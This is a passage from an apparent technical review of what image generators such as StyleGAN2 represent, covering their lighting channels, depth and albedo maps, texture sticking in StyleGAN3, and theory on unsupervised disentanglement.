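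Küchler and colleagues used the 80 per cent of pictures on which each editor did best. For switching the bulb on, the average error ranged from 0.81 for Google's Nano Banana Pro to 2.34 for OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. They found the best editors remarkably consistent with real physics. All six editors did worse in areas that received less of the bulb's light, and in a scene with glasses inside a glass cabinet, none of the results they show was correct.

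Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026), in *Shedding Light*, asked 16 image models to paint two grey spheres into photographs of rooms. The photographs had included real spheres in the same places, which the researchers covered with plain grey circles. The shading on a matt sphere shows where the main light comes from, so they could compare the light direction on the painted spheres with that on the real ones.

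The median error in the light's direction ranged from 11.4 degrees for the best model to 34.8 for the worst. The measurement could be off by up to about 9 degrees, so the best model may be close to the limit of what this test can detect. With the three worst models excluded, the error was about 12 degrees for light from the front and 42 degrees for light from above and behind. Newer models weren't clearly better, and the most accurate one dated from November 2024.

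The two spheres also show whether a model only copies the colours around each sphere. In a real room, light from a nearby source reaches two places from different directions. For 12 of the 16 models, the median error in the difference between these directions was 5 degrees or less, which copying nearby colours can't explain.

Most of the errors were still smaller than the 30 to 40 degrees at which people in earlier studies began to notice inconsistent lighting. Giroux and colleagues conclude that the models favor plausible lighting over physically correct lighting. For the same reason, the relit GAN bedrooms could look convincing even with much of their light in the wrong places.

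### A model of light, or regions that brighten together?

If the lamp channel controls a rough model of illumination, StyleGAN2 must represent how much light the lamp gives off, and later layers must use the layout of the room to compute how much reaches each surface. Alternatively, the generator may have learned only which regions tend to be bright together, such as a lampshade, the wall behind it and the ceiling above.

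The lamp channel and StyLitGAN's offsets adapt to each room, so they don't just paste the same bright patch into every picture. But a layer that had learned to brighten wall-like regions near lamp-like shapes would also produce different lighting in different rooms, without representing distance or what blocks the light.

*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* describes a similar link between distant objects. In a Progressive GAN trained on kitchens, adding windows to a wall also added reflections to shiny tabletops. The paper calls this a rule that "approximates the physical propagation of light". The researchers then reversed the rule by changing one layer's weights in a single direction, using 15 pairs of scenes with and without bright windows. After the change, adding windows made the reflections dimmer.

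The ease of reversing the lighting doesn't prove that the generator learned only an association between windows and reflections, because someone could do the same in a physically accurate rendering program by changing one minus sign. It would help to know whether the light on walls and floors reversed too. If it did, all these effects probably depend on a shared representation of light. If only the tabletops changed, the generator more likely stores a separate association for them.

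The invented lamps fit the association account better. Light travels from a lamp to a wall, but an association works in both directions, so a bright wall also makes a lamp more likely. A generator that has learned the association could therefore brighten a room by adding a lamp. If it had a model of illumination that kept the room fixed, it would have to use the lamps and windows already there. The dark patches also fit the association account, though they appear only at unusual settings.

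These results favour a learned pattern that depends on the layout of the room. Such a pattern could be detailed enough to work as a rough model of illumination in ordinary bedrooms, where the two accounts predict nearly the same pictures. Their predictions would differ more in unusual rooms, such as one with a lamp on the floor or a screen between the lamp and the wall. If raising the lamp channel left the wall behind the screen dark, and moving the screen moved the shadow correctly, it would be hard to explain the result as a learned pattern of regions that usually brighten together.

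## Does the generator represent depth, surfaces and perspective?

Before a rendering program computes any pixels, it has a description of the scene that includes the distance, direction and colour of each surface. Finding a similar description in StyleGAN would be better evidence that it models the room than finding a channel that controls a lamp.

In 1978, the computer vision researchers Barrow and Tenenbaum named maps of such properties "intrinsic images". A depth map gives the distance from the camera to the surface at each pixel, and a normal map gives the direction the surface faces. An albedo map gives the surface's own colour, meaning the share of light it reflects, and a shading map gives the light that reaches it. For matt surfaces, the picture is roughly the product of the last two:

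$$I = A \cdot S$$

Many different scenes can produce the same picture. A patch has a brightness of 8 if its albedo is 0.8 and its shading is 10, but also if its albedo is 0.4 and its shading is 20. Networks that estimate maps of properties such as albedo and shading from photographs therefore usually learn from large sets of labelled examples.

### One offset for every room

Bhattad and colleagues looked for intrinsic images in a StyleGAN2 that other researchers had trained on bedrooms. They found a single offset, d, that made the generator output a depth map instead of a picture when added to any generated room's W+ code. Other offsets produced surface directions, albedo, shading or a mask of one kind of object, such as lamps. They did not change the generator's weights.

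To find d, they generated rooms, ran the pictures through a network trained to estimate depth, and adjusted d to reduce the difference between that network's map and StyleGAN's:

$$\min_{d}\ \mathbb{E}_{w}\,\lVert P(G(w)) - G(w+d)\rVert_1$$

Here G(w) is the picture, P is the depth network, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences between pixels. The search typically used about 2,000 rooms, though 200 were often enough, and took less than two minutes on one graphics processor.

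Each layer computes its styles with an affine map, s = Aw + b, so adding the offset d to w changes them to A(w + d) + b = s + Ad. The shift Ad is the same for every room, so the layout must come from the room's own code, w, as with StyLitGAN's lighting offsets. Perhaps the offset weakens feature maps that carry colour and texture, and strengthens others that vary with distance.

StyleGAN's depth maps had an error of 0.102, lower than the 0.124 to 0.139 of four networks trained to estimate depth. It did worse on surface directions, with an error of 0.083 compared with about 0.050 for three trained networks. Its object masks had an average IoU of 0.82 with those of a leading segmentation network, compared with 0.88 for a second trained network.

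The low depth error shows that StyleGAN can closely match the estimates of a network called ZoeDepth, but not that StyleGAN's depth maps are more accurate than those of the four competitors. These rooms don't exist, so nobody can measure their true depth, and Bhattad and colleagues used ZoeDepth's estimates as the correct answers. They had also adjusted the offset to agree with ZoeDepth, but nobody had adjusted the competitors this way.

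The albedo and shading maps are more surprising. Bhattad and colleagues searched for the two offsets separately, and neither search required the product of the maps to match the original picture. Yet in their examples the product was close to the original, and closer than the product of the two maps from the network that had guided both searches.

### Did the search find the maps or build them?

An offset in W+ has several thousand adjustable numbers, so the search might have assembled a rough depth map from features that serve other purposes. Some of the depth is also easy to guess, because in most bedroom pictures the floor at the bottom is close and the wall in the middle is far away. The same blurry gradient for every room would get some of the depth right. The comparison doesn't include a fixed gradient like this, so we can't tell how much of the score it would explain.

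As a control, Bhattad and colleagues searched for an offset that would swap the left and right halves of the picture and found none, which shows that an offset can't make StyleGAN perform every image operation. But a style multiplies a feature map by the same number at every position, so it is poorly suited to moving a bed across a room, whatever the network has learned. A harder control would be a map that lines up with the picture but has no use in drawing it, such as an arbitrary recolouring. If an offset could produce that just as easily, the depth maps would be much weaker evidence that the generator represents depth.

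Lighting is a better test, because turning on a lamp doesn't change which way a wall faces. Bhattad and colleagues relit 214 generated rooms in 16 ways, using the offsets from StyLitGAN. Trained networks' estimates of surface direction changed by about 8 degrees on average, while StyleGAN's changed much less. So StyleGAN's maps don't simply copy the errors of the network that guided the search. But the maps could also be steadier because the offset for surface directions is much larger than the one for lighting and masks its effect.

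The offsets don't work reliably on codes recovered from real photographs. Bhattad and colleagues blame the inversion methods, which is plausible because ordinary edits also work less well on inverted codes. Because of this failure, nobody could check StyleGAN's maps against distances measured in a real room.

### Small additions to the weights

Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, extended the search to other kinds of generator. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a network's weights as they are and adds a small trainable correction. If a layer multiplies its input a by a matrix W, the corrected layer computes

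$$o = Wa + W_u W_l a$$

where W_u is tall and narrow and W_l is short and wide. For a 512 by 512 matrix, W has 262,144 weights. If the two new matrices share an inner dimension of 8, they have only 8,192 between them.

In StyleGAN, Du and colleagues corrected the affine maps that turn w into styles. The additions came to 0.57 per cent of StyleGAN2's weights. Unlike a fixed offset, such a correction can shift the styles differently in each room, so it gives the search more freedom. They trained a separate correction for each kind of map and again used other networks' estimates as the correct answers. For surface directions, the mean errors were:

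| Generator | Trained on | Error |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | Bedrooms | 13.9° |
| StyleGAN-XL, a later GAN | Faces | 15.3° |
| Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model | Varied pictures | 16.6° |
| StyleGAN2 | Faces | 16.9° |
| VQGAN, an autoregressive model | Faces | 20.0° |
| StyleGAN-XL | ImageNet, a collection of many kinds of object | 24.1° |

Du and colleagues count the last case as a failure and attribute it to the poor quality of that generator's pictures.

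To check whether the added weights could have learned to estimate surface directions by themselves, the researchers gave Stable Diffusion's network random weights and trained the same kind of correction on it. The results were poor, so the correction depends on features that the network learned while training to generate pictures. Stable Diffusion produced believable maps after the correction was trained on only 250 labelled pictures, while the supervised network they compared it with had trained on more than 12 million.

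They also report that generators with more realistic pictures give more accurate maps. Among the three face generators, this held for depth and surface directions, but the order was reversed for shading, where VQGAN had the lowest error despite producing the least realistic pictures.

Du and colleagues also applied LoRA to DINOv2, a network that analyses pictures but can't generate them. On real photographs with measured surface directions, its mean error was 19.7 degrees, against 20.3 for Stable Diffusion and 18.9 for the supervised network. A network can therefore contain recoverable information about surfaces without using it to draw anything, which makes it harder to tell from the maps how a generator draws. Du and colleagues acknowledge that how generators use this information is "still ambiguous". Finding out would require changing the depth information partway through generation and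 checking whether the picture changed to match.

### A solid face from flat pictures

In *Do 2D GANs Know 3D Shape?*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2020) recovered shapes from StyleGAN2 without depth labels. They started with a picture of a face and treated the face as an egg-like ellipsoid. They then wrapped the picture around this shape and rendered it from random angles under random lighting. The resulting images were distorted, but they showed roughly how a face's appearance changes when it turns.

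Next, Pan and colleagues used an encoder to search for StyleGAN2 codes that reproduced these distorted pictures. Because StyleGAN2 mostly generates natural faces, its versions kept the turn of the head and the change of light but lost much of the distortion. The researchers then fitted a new shape to these views and repeated the whole process, for four rounds in all.

They tested the method on 500 faces from a benchmark built on a 3D face model, so the true shapes were known:

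| Method | Depth error (× 100) | Surface-direction error |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on true depth | 0.42 | 10.8° |
| StyleGAN2, starting from an ellipsoid | 0.76 | 14.8° |
| Unsup3d, a network designed to learn shape from pictures | 0.81 | 16.3° |
| StyleGAN2, starting from a flat surface | 1.02 | 20.5° |
| The average true face, used for every picture | 1.98 | 23.0° |

The bedroom comparison lacks a baseline like the one in the last row. StyleGAN2's shapes are clearly more accurate than that baseline, so they must capture something about individual faces. The exact starting shape mattered little. Halving the height of the ellipsoid or shifting it by a quarter of the picture's width left the depth error below 0.78. But a flat start did worse, because turning a flat picture doesn't show how a face looks from the side.

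The StyleGAN2 and Unsup3d results in the table also rely on the assumption that faces are symmetrical. Without it, StyleGAN2's surface-direction error rose only to 17.1 degrees, while Unsup3d's rose to 33.8.

This is good evidence that StyleGAN2 can show nearly the same face from several sides, consistently enough for one solid shape to fit all the views. It is weaker evidence about how the generator does this, because the rendering program supplied the rules of perspective and shading. Someone could likewise work out a statue's shape from photographs taken around it, although nothing in the photographs represents depth.

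The method also worked for cats, cars and buildings, but often gave inaccurate shapes for horses. Pan and colleagues point out that an ellipsoid is a poor guide to how a horse looks from another angle, so the errors may come from the method rather than the generator.

### Shadows and vanishing points

A generator that computed its pictures from an accurate model of a scene would get perspective right automatically. Parallel lines in a room, such as the edges of the floor and ceiling along one wall, would converge towards a single vanishing point in the picture, and the shadows would be consistent with the same light position.

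Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, tested this on text-to-image generators, mostly diffusion models. They trained a classifier to detect generated pictures from their pixels, and kept the pictures on which it did no better than guessing. This removed most of the giveaways in colour and texture. They then applied three other classifiers that received no pixels. One received the outlines of objects and their shadows, another the straight lines in the picture, and the third an estimate of how each pixel relates to the horizon and vanishing points.

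Each classifier's score is the probability that it rates a random generated picture as more likely to be fake than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the pictures where the pixel classifier had failed, the line classifier scored 0.82 for indoor scenes and the perspective classifier scored 0.84 for outdoor ones. Classifiers trained on pictures from the generator Kandinsky also worked on pictures from several others, including DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly.

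Generated images can differ from photographs in geometry without containing errors. If a generator showed rooms from straight ahead more often than photographers do, the lines in its images would distinguish them from photographs even if the perspective were perfect. Sarkar and colleagues found that simple statistics about lines and shadows could detect generated images better than chance, though less well than the classifiers. But the regions that most influenced the classifiers often contained visible mistakes, such as two chairs whose shadows implied different light sources.

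These errors are compatible with fairly good depth maps, because vanishing points are very sensitive to small mistakes. Suppose the top and bottom edges of a wall are 100 pixels apart at one side of a picture. The bottom edge is level and the top edge slopes down at 10 degrees, so the two would meet about 570 pixels away. If the generator draws the top edge at 8 degrees instead, they meet about 710 pixels away, which moves the vanishing point by about 140 pixels but would alter a depth map only slightly. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that generators have trouble coordinating precise details over long distances, and that fixing this will take a new kind of architecture rather than more data.

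Newer generators have improved unevenly. Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5 score higher than their predecessors on *PICABench* (2025), a test of physical realism in image editing. But *ControlVP* (2025) reports that models such as Stable Diffusion still often fail to make parallel lines converge correctly, especially in pictures of buildings. Size alone doesn't seem to help with light, since Giroux and colleagues found no correlation between a model's parameter count and its error in light direction.

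People can now also ask a generator for a depth map with a written prompt. In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, Di, Wang and Xie (2026) did this for photographs of real scenes and rescaled each map to best fit the measured depths. On one set of indoor scenes, Nano Banana Pro, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2 had average errors of 11 to 13 per cent, against 4.5 per cent for a specialised depth network. Another generator, Qwen-Edit-2511, reached 5.6 per cent, but its training had included depth maps. The makers of the first three haven't disclosed their training data, so these maps can't show that a generator learned depth from ordinary pictures alone.

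None of the generators that Di and colleagues tried could reliably produce maps of surface direction. Some of the maps looked plausible but were entirely wrong. This is odd if the generators have accurate depth, because the direction a surface faces follows from how depth changes between neighbouring pixels. However, the prompt required a particular colour code for directions, and the generators may not have followed it. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) introduced Vision Banana, a model that can do the task after extra training on such instructions.

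### Skin that stays behind when the face moves

StyleGAN2 has a different problem with geometry, which is easiest to see in animations. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) reports that much of StyleGAN2's fine detail stays at the same pixel positions while the face moves, an effect it calls "texture sticking". When a real head moves, details such as pores move with it.

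Averaging many pictures generated from slightly different codes shows whether fur moves with the animal. If it did, the average would be evenly blurred, but with StyleGAN2 much of the fur stays sharp. The coarse layers mainly control whether there is fur, while the finer layers set its exact position.

The finer layers can get position information from several unintended sources, including the image borders and the noise inputs. The subtlest is aliasing, a faint trace of the pixel grid. Suppose a layer enlarges a 4 by 4 grid to 8 by 8 by copying each value into a block of four. Later layers can then distinguish odd positions from even ones. Each enlargement leaves a similar trace, and later layers can combine these traces to compute exact positions in the image.

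StyleGAN3 removes these clues. Karras and colleagues dropped the noise, extended the feature maps beyond the picture's borders, and added filters that suppress the traces of the grid. The aim was equivariance, which means that shifting the generator's spatial input z₀ by t should give the same result as shifting the finished picture:

$$g(t[z_0]; w) = t[g(z_0; w)]$$

For faces, the typical mismatch between the two sides fell from about 16 per cent of the brightness range in a slightly modified StyleGAN2 to less than 0.1 per cent in StyleGAN3. Some of StyleGAN3's feature maps also work as a coordinate system attached to the surface of the face, although nobody built one in. This lets later layers place details on the skin instead of on the screen.

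StyleGAN3 and the modified StyleGAN2 match the training photographs about equally well as measured by FID (3.67 and 3.79), but only StyleGAN3 moves the skin with the face. Each photograph shows a single moment, so a generator can produce convincing stills without learning that pores move with the nose. Even in StyleGAN3, the teeth don't move correctly when the head turns. Karras and colleagues suspect that the discriminator gives higher scores to images with front teeth at certain pixel positions.

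StyleGAN3 improved movement, but *Third Time's the Charm?* (2022) found its latent space somewhat more entangled than those of its predecessors. A generator can therefore have good separate controls for glasses and smiles but render a moving face badly, and fixing the movement can make the controls slightly worse.

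## Why do interpretable channels appear without labels?

StyleGAN2 learned separate controls for glasses and smiles from unlabelled pictures, which a theorem seems to rule out. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that pictures alone can't determine which factors of variation produced them. Infinitely many sets of factors fit the same pictures equally well, including sets in which every factor mixes properties people would keep apart.

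### Two generators that draw the same faces

Imagine a collection of portraits in which only two things vary, the strength of the smile, s, and the thickness of the glasses, g. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and neither depends on the other. A generator G(s, g) with one input for each could match this collection perfectly. Now define two new numbers:

$$a = \frac{s+g}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad\qquad b = \frac{s-g}{\sqrt{2}}$$

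Each has a mean of 0 and a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and for jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence. So a and b are also independent standard normals, and a second generator can take them as inputs, undo the mixing and draw the same faces:

$$G'(a,b) = G\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}},\ \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Given random normal inputs, G and G′ produce the same portraits with the same frequency. But in G′, raising a by 1 strengthens both the smile and the glasses by 0.71, while raising b by 1 strengthens the smile and weakens the glasses. A discriminator that receives only portraits can't distinguish the two generators, however many portraits it compares.

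The theorem generalises this example to any two or more independent factors z with a density p(z) = ∏p(z_i). There are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z:

$$\frac{\partial f_i(\mathbf{u})}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j, \text{ almost everywhere}$$

A code that separates the factors z therefore mixes the factors f(z), and both sets of factors fit the data equally well. Locatello and colleagues call this very intuitive for normal distributions, but it also holds for distributions that change when rotated. If smile and glasses are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, one can convert both to normal variables, mix them as above and convert them back. Across faces, the new values are again independent and uniform. For example, a face with a smile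 of 0.84 and glasses of 0.50 has normal values of 1 and 0, which mix to 0.71 and 0.71 and convert back to 0.76 and 0.76.

Locatello and colleagues conclude that success depends on inductive biases, meaning whatever leads a method to one solution among the many that fit the data. The method needs biases that narrow down the solutions, and the data need a structure that makes those solutions the right ones. They don't conclude that the task is hopeless in practice.

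In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress a picture into a short code and reconstruct it, on seven data sets with known factors. They used six training methods, all of which encouraged the numbers in the code to be independent. The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in how well the models separated the factors. The rest came from settings and random starting points, and they found no way to tell a good run from a bad one without labels. They reached the same conclusion with more than 14,000 models in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020).

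These models were not GANs, so we can't infer from their failures how StyleGAN2 should behave. But the theorem describes StyleGAN2's random input z very well. The first layer of the mapping network multiplies z by a matrix, and a change to that matrix can cancel any rotation of z. Nothing in training therefore favours aligning the coordinates of z with attributes, which fits the low disentanglement score that Wu and colleagues measured for Z. The styles scored much higher, so something after z must align them with attributes.

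### A space that training can reshape

Karras and colleagues illustrate why W's adjustable distribution might help by describing a training set that contains women with hair of any length but only short-haired men. The normal distribution of z has no gap where long-haired men would be, so the generator must bend the relation between z and the picture to keep any part of Z from producing them. In W, the mapping network can leave the region for long-haired men empty, so masculinity and hair length can each follow a straight direction.

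This argument shows that W can be less warped, but it doesn't show that training will make it so. Karras and colleagues hypothesize that training pushes W in that direction because realistic images should be easier to generate from a disentangled code. They introduced two measures to test this idea.

Perceptual path length measures how much the picture changes when a code moves a tiny step of ε = 0.0001 along the way from one random code to another:

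$$l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\, d\big(G(\text{code at } t),\, G(\text{code at } t+\epsilon)\big)\right]$$

Here d estimates how different two pictures look to a person. A high value is a sign of warping, such as when a feature appears halfway between two faces that both lack it.

For separability, they used classifiers to label generated faces for 40 attributes, and then fitted a flat boundary through the codes for each attribute. The score is exp(Σ H(Y_i|X_i)), where H(Y_i|X_i) is the remaining uncertainty about attribute i when one knows which side of the boundary a code is on. A perfect score is 1, and lower is better on both measures:

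| Generator | Space | Path length | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | Z | 412.0 | 10.78 |
| Older design with a mapping network | Z | 896.2 | 170.29 |
| Older design with a mapping network | W | 324.5 | 6.52 |
| StyleGAN without noise | W | 446.2 | 3.61 |
| StyleGAN with noise | W | 200.5 | 3.54 |
| StyleGAN with noise and style mixing | W | 234.0 | 3.79 |

The most informative comparison is between the older design with and without a mapping network, since nothing else changes. With the network, W was less entangled than the original Z, but the new Z was far more entangled. This supports the conjecture that the rest of the generator works better with a less entangled code and that the mapping network warps Z to produce one.

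The path-length results are less clear. Without noise, StyleGAN's W had a longer path length than the older generator's Z. Adding noise more than halved it, perhaps because w no longer had to determine the position of every hair. Path length also rose gradually late in training while FID continued to improve. Karras and colleagues interpret this as the code becoming more entangled in exchange for better pictures, so a closer match to the photographs evidently doesn't guarantee better separation.

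Neither measure can explain why single coordinates matter. Rotating W keeps straight paths straight and flat boundaries flat, so it changes neither score. Even a perfect score would not distinguish the coordinates (s, g) from (a, b).

The same is true of path-length regularisation, a penalty that Karras and colleagues added in StyleGAN2:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w,y}\left(\lVert J_w^T y \rVert_2 - a\right)^2$$

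The Jacobian J_w describes how each pixel changes when each coordinate of w changes slightly, y is an image of random noise, and a is a running average of the lengths (unrelated to the mixture a above). In high dimensions, the penalty is lowest when every coordinate changes the picture by the same amount and different coordinates change it in perpendicular directions. Steps of equal length in W then change the picture by equal amounts.

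Karras and colleagues introduced the path length penalty to improve image quality and make training more reliable. Path length fell from 158.0 to 122.5 for faces and from 981.6 to 651.2 for cars, though FID for cars worsened from 2.83 to 3.43. The resulting generator was also easier to invert. The penalty can straighten W, but it doesn't determine the axes, because if the columns of the generator's Jacobian J are perpendicular and equally long, the columns of JR are too, for any rotation R.

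### What makes a single channel special?

Style mixing breaks the symmetry only between layers. During training, the network switches from one code to another partway through its layers, so it can't rely on neighbouring layers having matching styles. Karras and colleagues tested this by mixing codes in trained generators. With two codes per face, FID (lower is better) was 8.22 for a generator trained without mixing and 5.11 for one trained with mixing on 90 per cent of images. With four codes, the figures were 17.41 and 9.03.

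This is direct evidence that mixing makes the layers more independent. However, mixing made W slightly worse on both measures in the table, perhaps because some attributes depend on coarse and fine layers together. Mixing also can't explain why a single channel, out of the hundreds in one layer, controls the smile.

According to Wu and colleagues, the channels are clean because each style scales only one feature map. To see why this could matter, suppose one feature map, h₁, carries the pattern for glasses and another, h₂, carries the pattern for a smile. With styles s₁ and s₂, the layer can pass on s₁h₁ and s₂h₂, so doubling s₁ doubles the glasses pattern without changing the smile pattern.

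Now replace the two maps with the mixtures m₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and m₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2, scaled by styles t₁ and t₂. Adding the scaled mixtures should recover the glasses:

$$\frac{t_1 m_1 + t_2 m_2}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{t_1+t_2}{2}\,h_1 + \frac{t_1-t_2}{2}\,h_2$$

The smile drops out only if t₁ = t₂. Doubling the glasses requires both styles to be 2, but then subtracting the mixtures gives 2h₂, so the smile doubles as well. No other fixed weights solve the problem. The calculation leaves out demodulation, but it shows that the layer can't compensate for a mixture of feature maps the way the mapping network can compensate for a rotation of z.

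If glasses and smiles vary separately in the photographs, a generator with one feature map for each can match the photographs more easily. This plausibly explains why clean channels appear, but it does not prove that training finds them, since later layers might compensate for maps that mix the two.

Like scaling, StyleGAN2's activation function acts on each feature map separately. After each convolution, it leaves positive values unchanged and shrinks negative ones to a fifth of their size. This also makes a single map different from a mixture of maps. The best evidence that the activation function matters comes from image classifiers.

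*Network Dissection* (2017) describes a test in which researchers randomly rotated the values of 256 units in one layer of the classifier AlexNet. The rotation preserves all the information but replaces each unit with a mixture of the originals. If all directions were equally meaningful, as many mixtures as original units should match a concept. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that rotation significantly reduced the matches in both networks tested. Earlier, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) had found random directions just as interpretable as single units, but that comparison relied on looking at the pictures that activated each direction most.

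*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) comes closer to isolating the cause. Rotation again made units less interpretable in an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, but not in a version without the activation function at the layer studied. That version also had far fewer units that matched concepts before rotation. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) also traces special axes to functions that act on each coordinate separately.

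But *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) points out that a special axis doesn't have to stand for one concept. It also found a weak preference for the given axes in a part of language models where no such function acts directly, so the explanation may be incomplete.

Progressive GAN has no mapping network, styles, style mixing or path-length penalty, but Bau and colleagues still found units for trees and doors in it. So none of these features is necessary for units that match objects. Styles may still help explain why changing one number is often enough to control an attribute in StyleGAN2.

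One could test this by training a StyleGAN2 in which each style scales a fixed random mixture of feature maps instead of a single map. If changing one style still gave clean edits, then the scaling probably determines the axes. If the clean controls stayed with the individual maps, the activation function would be the more likely cause.

### When can pictures reveal their factors?

Locatello and colleagues' theorem covers arbitrary generators. Other researchers have asked which restrictions make the factors identifiable, meaning that the data determine them uniquely except for their order and individual scales.

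Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, proved such a result for generators that are local isometries:

$$J(z)^T J(z) = I$$

With unlimited pictures, a two-step procedure recovers the factors under certain assumptions. One is that a small step in the factors changes the picture by the same amount in every direction. The others are that the factors are independent, that their distributions are sufficiently different from normal, and that their possible values form one connected region. These assumptions only need to hold after each factor has been put on a suitable scale.

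The procedure first uses distances between similar pictures to reconstruct the space of factors, up to a linear transformation. Then it searches for the directions whose distributions are least like a normal one. If smile and glasses are both uniform, their sum takes middle values more often than extreme ones, so it is closer to normal than either factor alone and can be recognized as a mixture. If the factors are normal, this step fails because every direction is equally normal. Converting uniform factors to normal ones and back also fails, because it stretches some parts of the space more than others, which violates the isometry.

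Horan and colleagues tested the procedure on eight sets of 3,000 StyleGAN2 pictures, each with two varying factors, such as a cat's pose and fur colour, and it worked on all eight. For one set of cats, the correlation between recovered and true factors was 0.97, compared with 0.39 for an autoencoder. But the "true" factors were directions in StyleGAN2's own W space, and StyleGAN2's path-length penalty pushes the mapping from W to pictures towards an isometry. The results are therefore stronger evidence about StyleGAN2 than about photographs. The sampling was also so dense that matching it with five factors would take about 490 million pictures.

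Path-length regularisation pushes StyleGAN2's generator towards isometry, which the theorem assumes. Exact isometry may not be essential, since *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) proves that a generator close to a local isometry still allows recovery up to a linear transformation and a small error. However, GAN training has no counterpart to the second step, the search for the least normal directions. The theorem therefore shows that pictures can contain enough information to identify the factors, but it doesn't show that StyleGAN2 uses that information.

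Independence is also a poor assumption for faces, where glasses correlate with age and bangs with gender. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) replaces it with two main conditions, plus technical ones on smoothness. Different factors must change the picture in perpendicular directions, though not necessarily by equal amounts, and every combination of factor values must be possible, even if some are rare.

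Their example is a ball on a rectangular field. Its position can be given as x and y, or as a distance and an angle from some point. Both pairs satisfy the first condition, but only x and y satisfy the second, that the factors can be combined freely, because the greatest possible distance depends on the angle. On a round field, distance and angle from the centre would be the better pair. The right factors therefore depend partly on what the data contain. A face collection without long-haired men, for example, violates the second condition.

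Simon and colleagues tested whether perpendicular effects matter by changing the noise in a VAE. An ordinary VAE adds separate random noise to each number in its code, which indirectly encourages the numbers to have perpendicular effects. The changed VAE used a more flexible kind of noise but kept the pressure towards independent numbers. The average disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on rendered 3D shapes and from 0.19 to 0.10 on simple 2D shapes. The ordinary VAE's score varied a lot between runs, but two other standard VAEs also scored well above the changed one on both data sets.

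Requiring channels to have perpendicular effects can distinguish G from G′, but only if those effects differ in size. Suppose a step in glasses changes the picture by 3 units and a step in smile changes it by 1, in perpendicular directions. The effects of a and b then have an overlap of (9 − 1)/2 = 4 instead of 0, so the mixture fails the requirement. If both steps change the picture by the same amount, the overlap is 0 and the mixture passes. StyleGAN2's penalty pushes towards equal changes.

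Locality offers another way to identify factors, and it looks more like what Wu and colleagues found in StyleSpace. In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) prove that when each factor changes its own set of pixels and can't be split further, a learned code recovers the factors if its parts also change separate sets of pixels. A related result allows overlaps if the true factors give the sparsest description of how the picture changes. For example, if a smile affects 20 pixels and glasses affect 30 others, two inputs that control them separately make 50 changes in total, while two inputs that each control a mix of both make 100, because each affects all 50 pixels.

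Many of StyleGAN2's channels are local, but its training has no term that rewards sparsity, so any preference for sparsity would have to come from the architecture. These results also fit lamps less well than glasses, because a lamp can brighten the whole room, including every pixel that a curtain control changes, so the two controls don't affect separate sets of pixels. Matthes and colleagues have a version of the results that allows overlapping effects, but it also excludes cases where one factor's pixels lie entirely within another's.

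### Gloss and brushstrokes

*Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* (Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano, 2026) tests StyleGAN2 on pictures made with known factors. The 10,080 pictures each show a single object and cover every combination of 3 painting styles (charcoal, ink pen and oil), 20 shapes, 4 kinds of lighting, 7 levels of gloss and 6 colours. The researchers trained a version of StyleGAN2 on these pictures without labels, then trained an encoder to turn each picture into a W+ code with 16 layers.

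Next, they used the known factors to measure how much each layer revealed about each one, after accounting for the others and for chance:

| Layers of W+ | Main information |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Shape and lighting |
| 6 | Gloss |
| 8 | Painting style |
| 9–15 | Colour |

A linear model using only the layer 6 codes predicted gloss levels that had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true levels, on pictures left out of its training. When a model predicted gloss from all the layers, shuffling the layer 6 codes worsened the prediction more than shuffling those of any other layer. The generator can therefore organise a material property by layer without being trained on labels for it.

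This is a weaker result than finding a single channel for gloss, because the linear model could use all 512 numbers in layer 6 of W+. Some of the separation may also come from the encoder, whose training included a term meant to encourage it. The data were also unusually favourable, because every combination of factors appeared equally often, which made gloss independent of the other factors.

Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues first considered an existing collection of more than 1.3 million pictures. Artists had painted a separate reference sphere for each level of gloss, so the brushstrokes changed along with the gloss. In a preliminary experiment, the network showed signs of grouping the pictures by brushstroke instead of by gloss.

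To prevent this, the researchers took the least glossy painted sphere in each style and divided it by a computer rendering of the same sphere to get a map of the brushstrokes. They then applied the same map to renderings at all seven levels of gloss. This change was needed to keep the strokes the same while the gloss varied. They expect freer ways of painting gloss, such as cross-hatching, would probably require some supervision.

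The network received no labels in either case, but in the second the researchers used their knowledge of gloss to choose what would vary in the pictures. Nobody can control a set of 70,000 Flickr portraits in this way to remove the correlation between glasses and age.

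## Do different networks arrive at the same units?

In the gloss experiments, the factors StyleGAN2 separated depended partly on how the researchers had prepared its training images. What a network separates also depends on its architecture, because images alone don't determine their factors of variation. Another network might therefore divide up a face or a church quite differently. If very different networks divide them the same way, the structure of faces and churches probably helps explain why.

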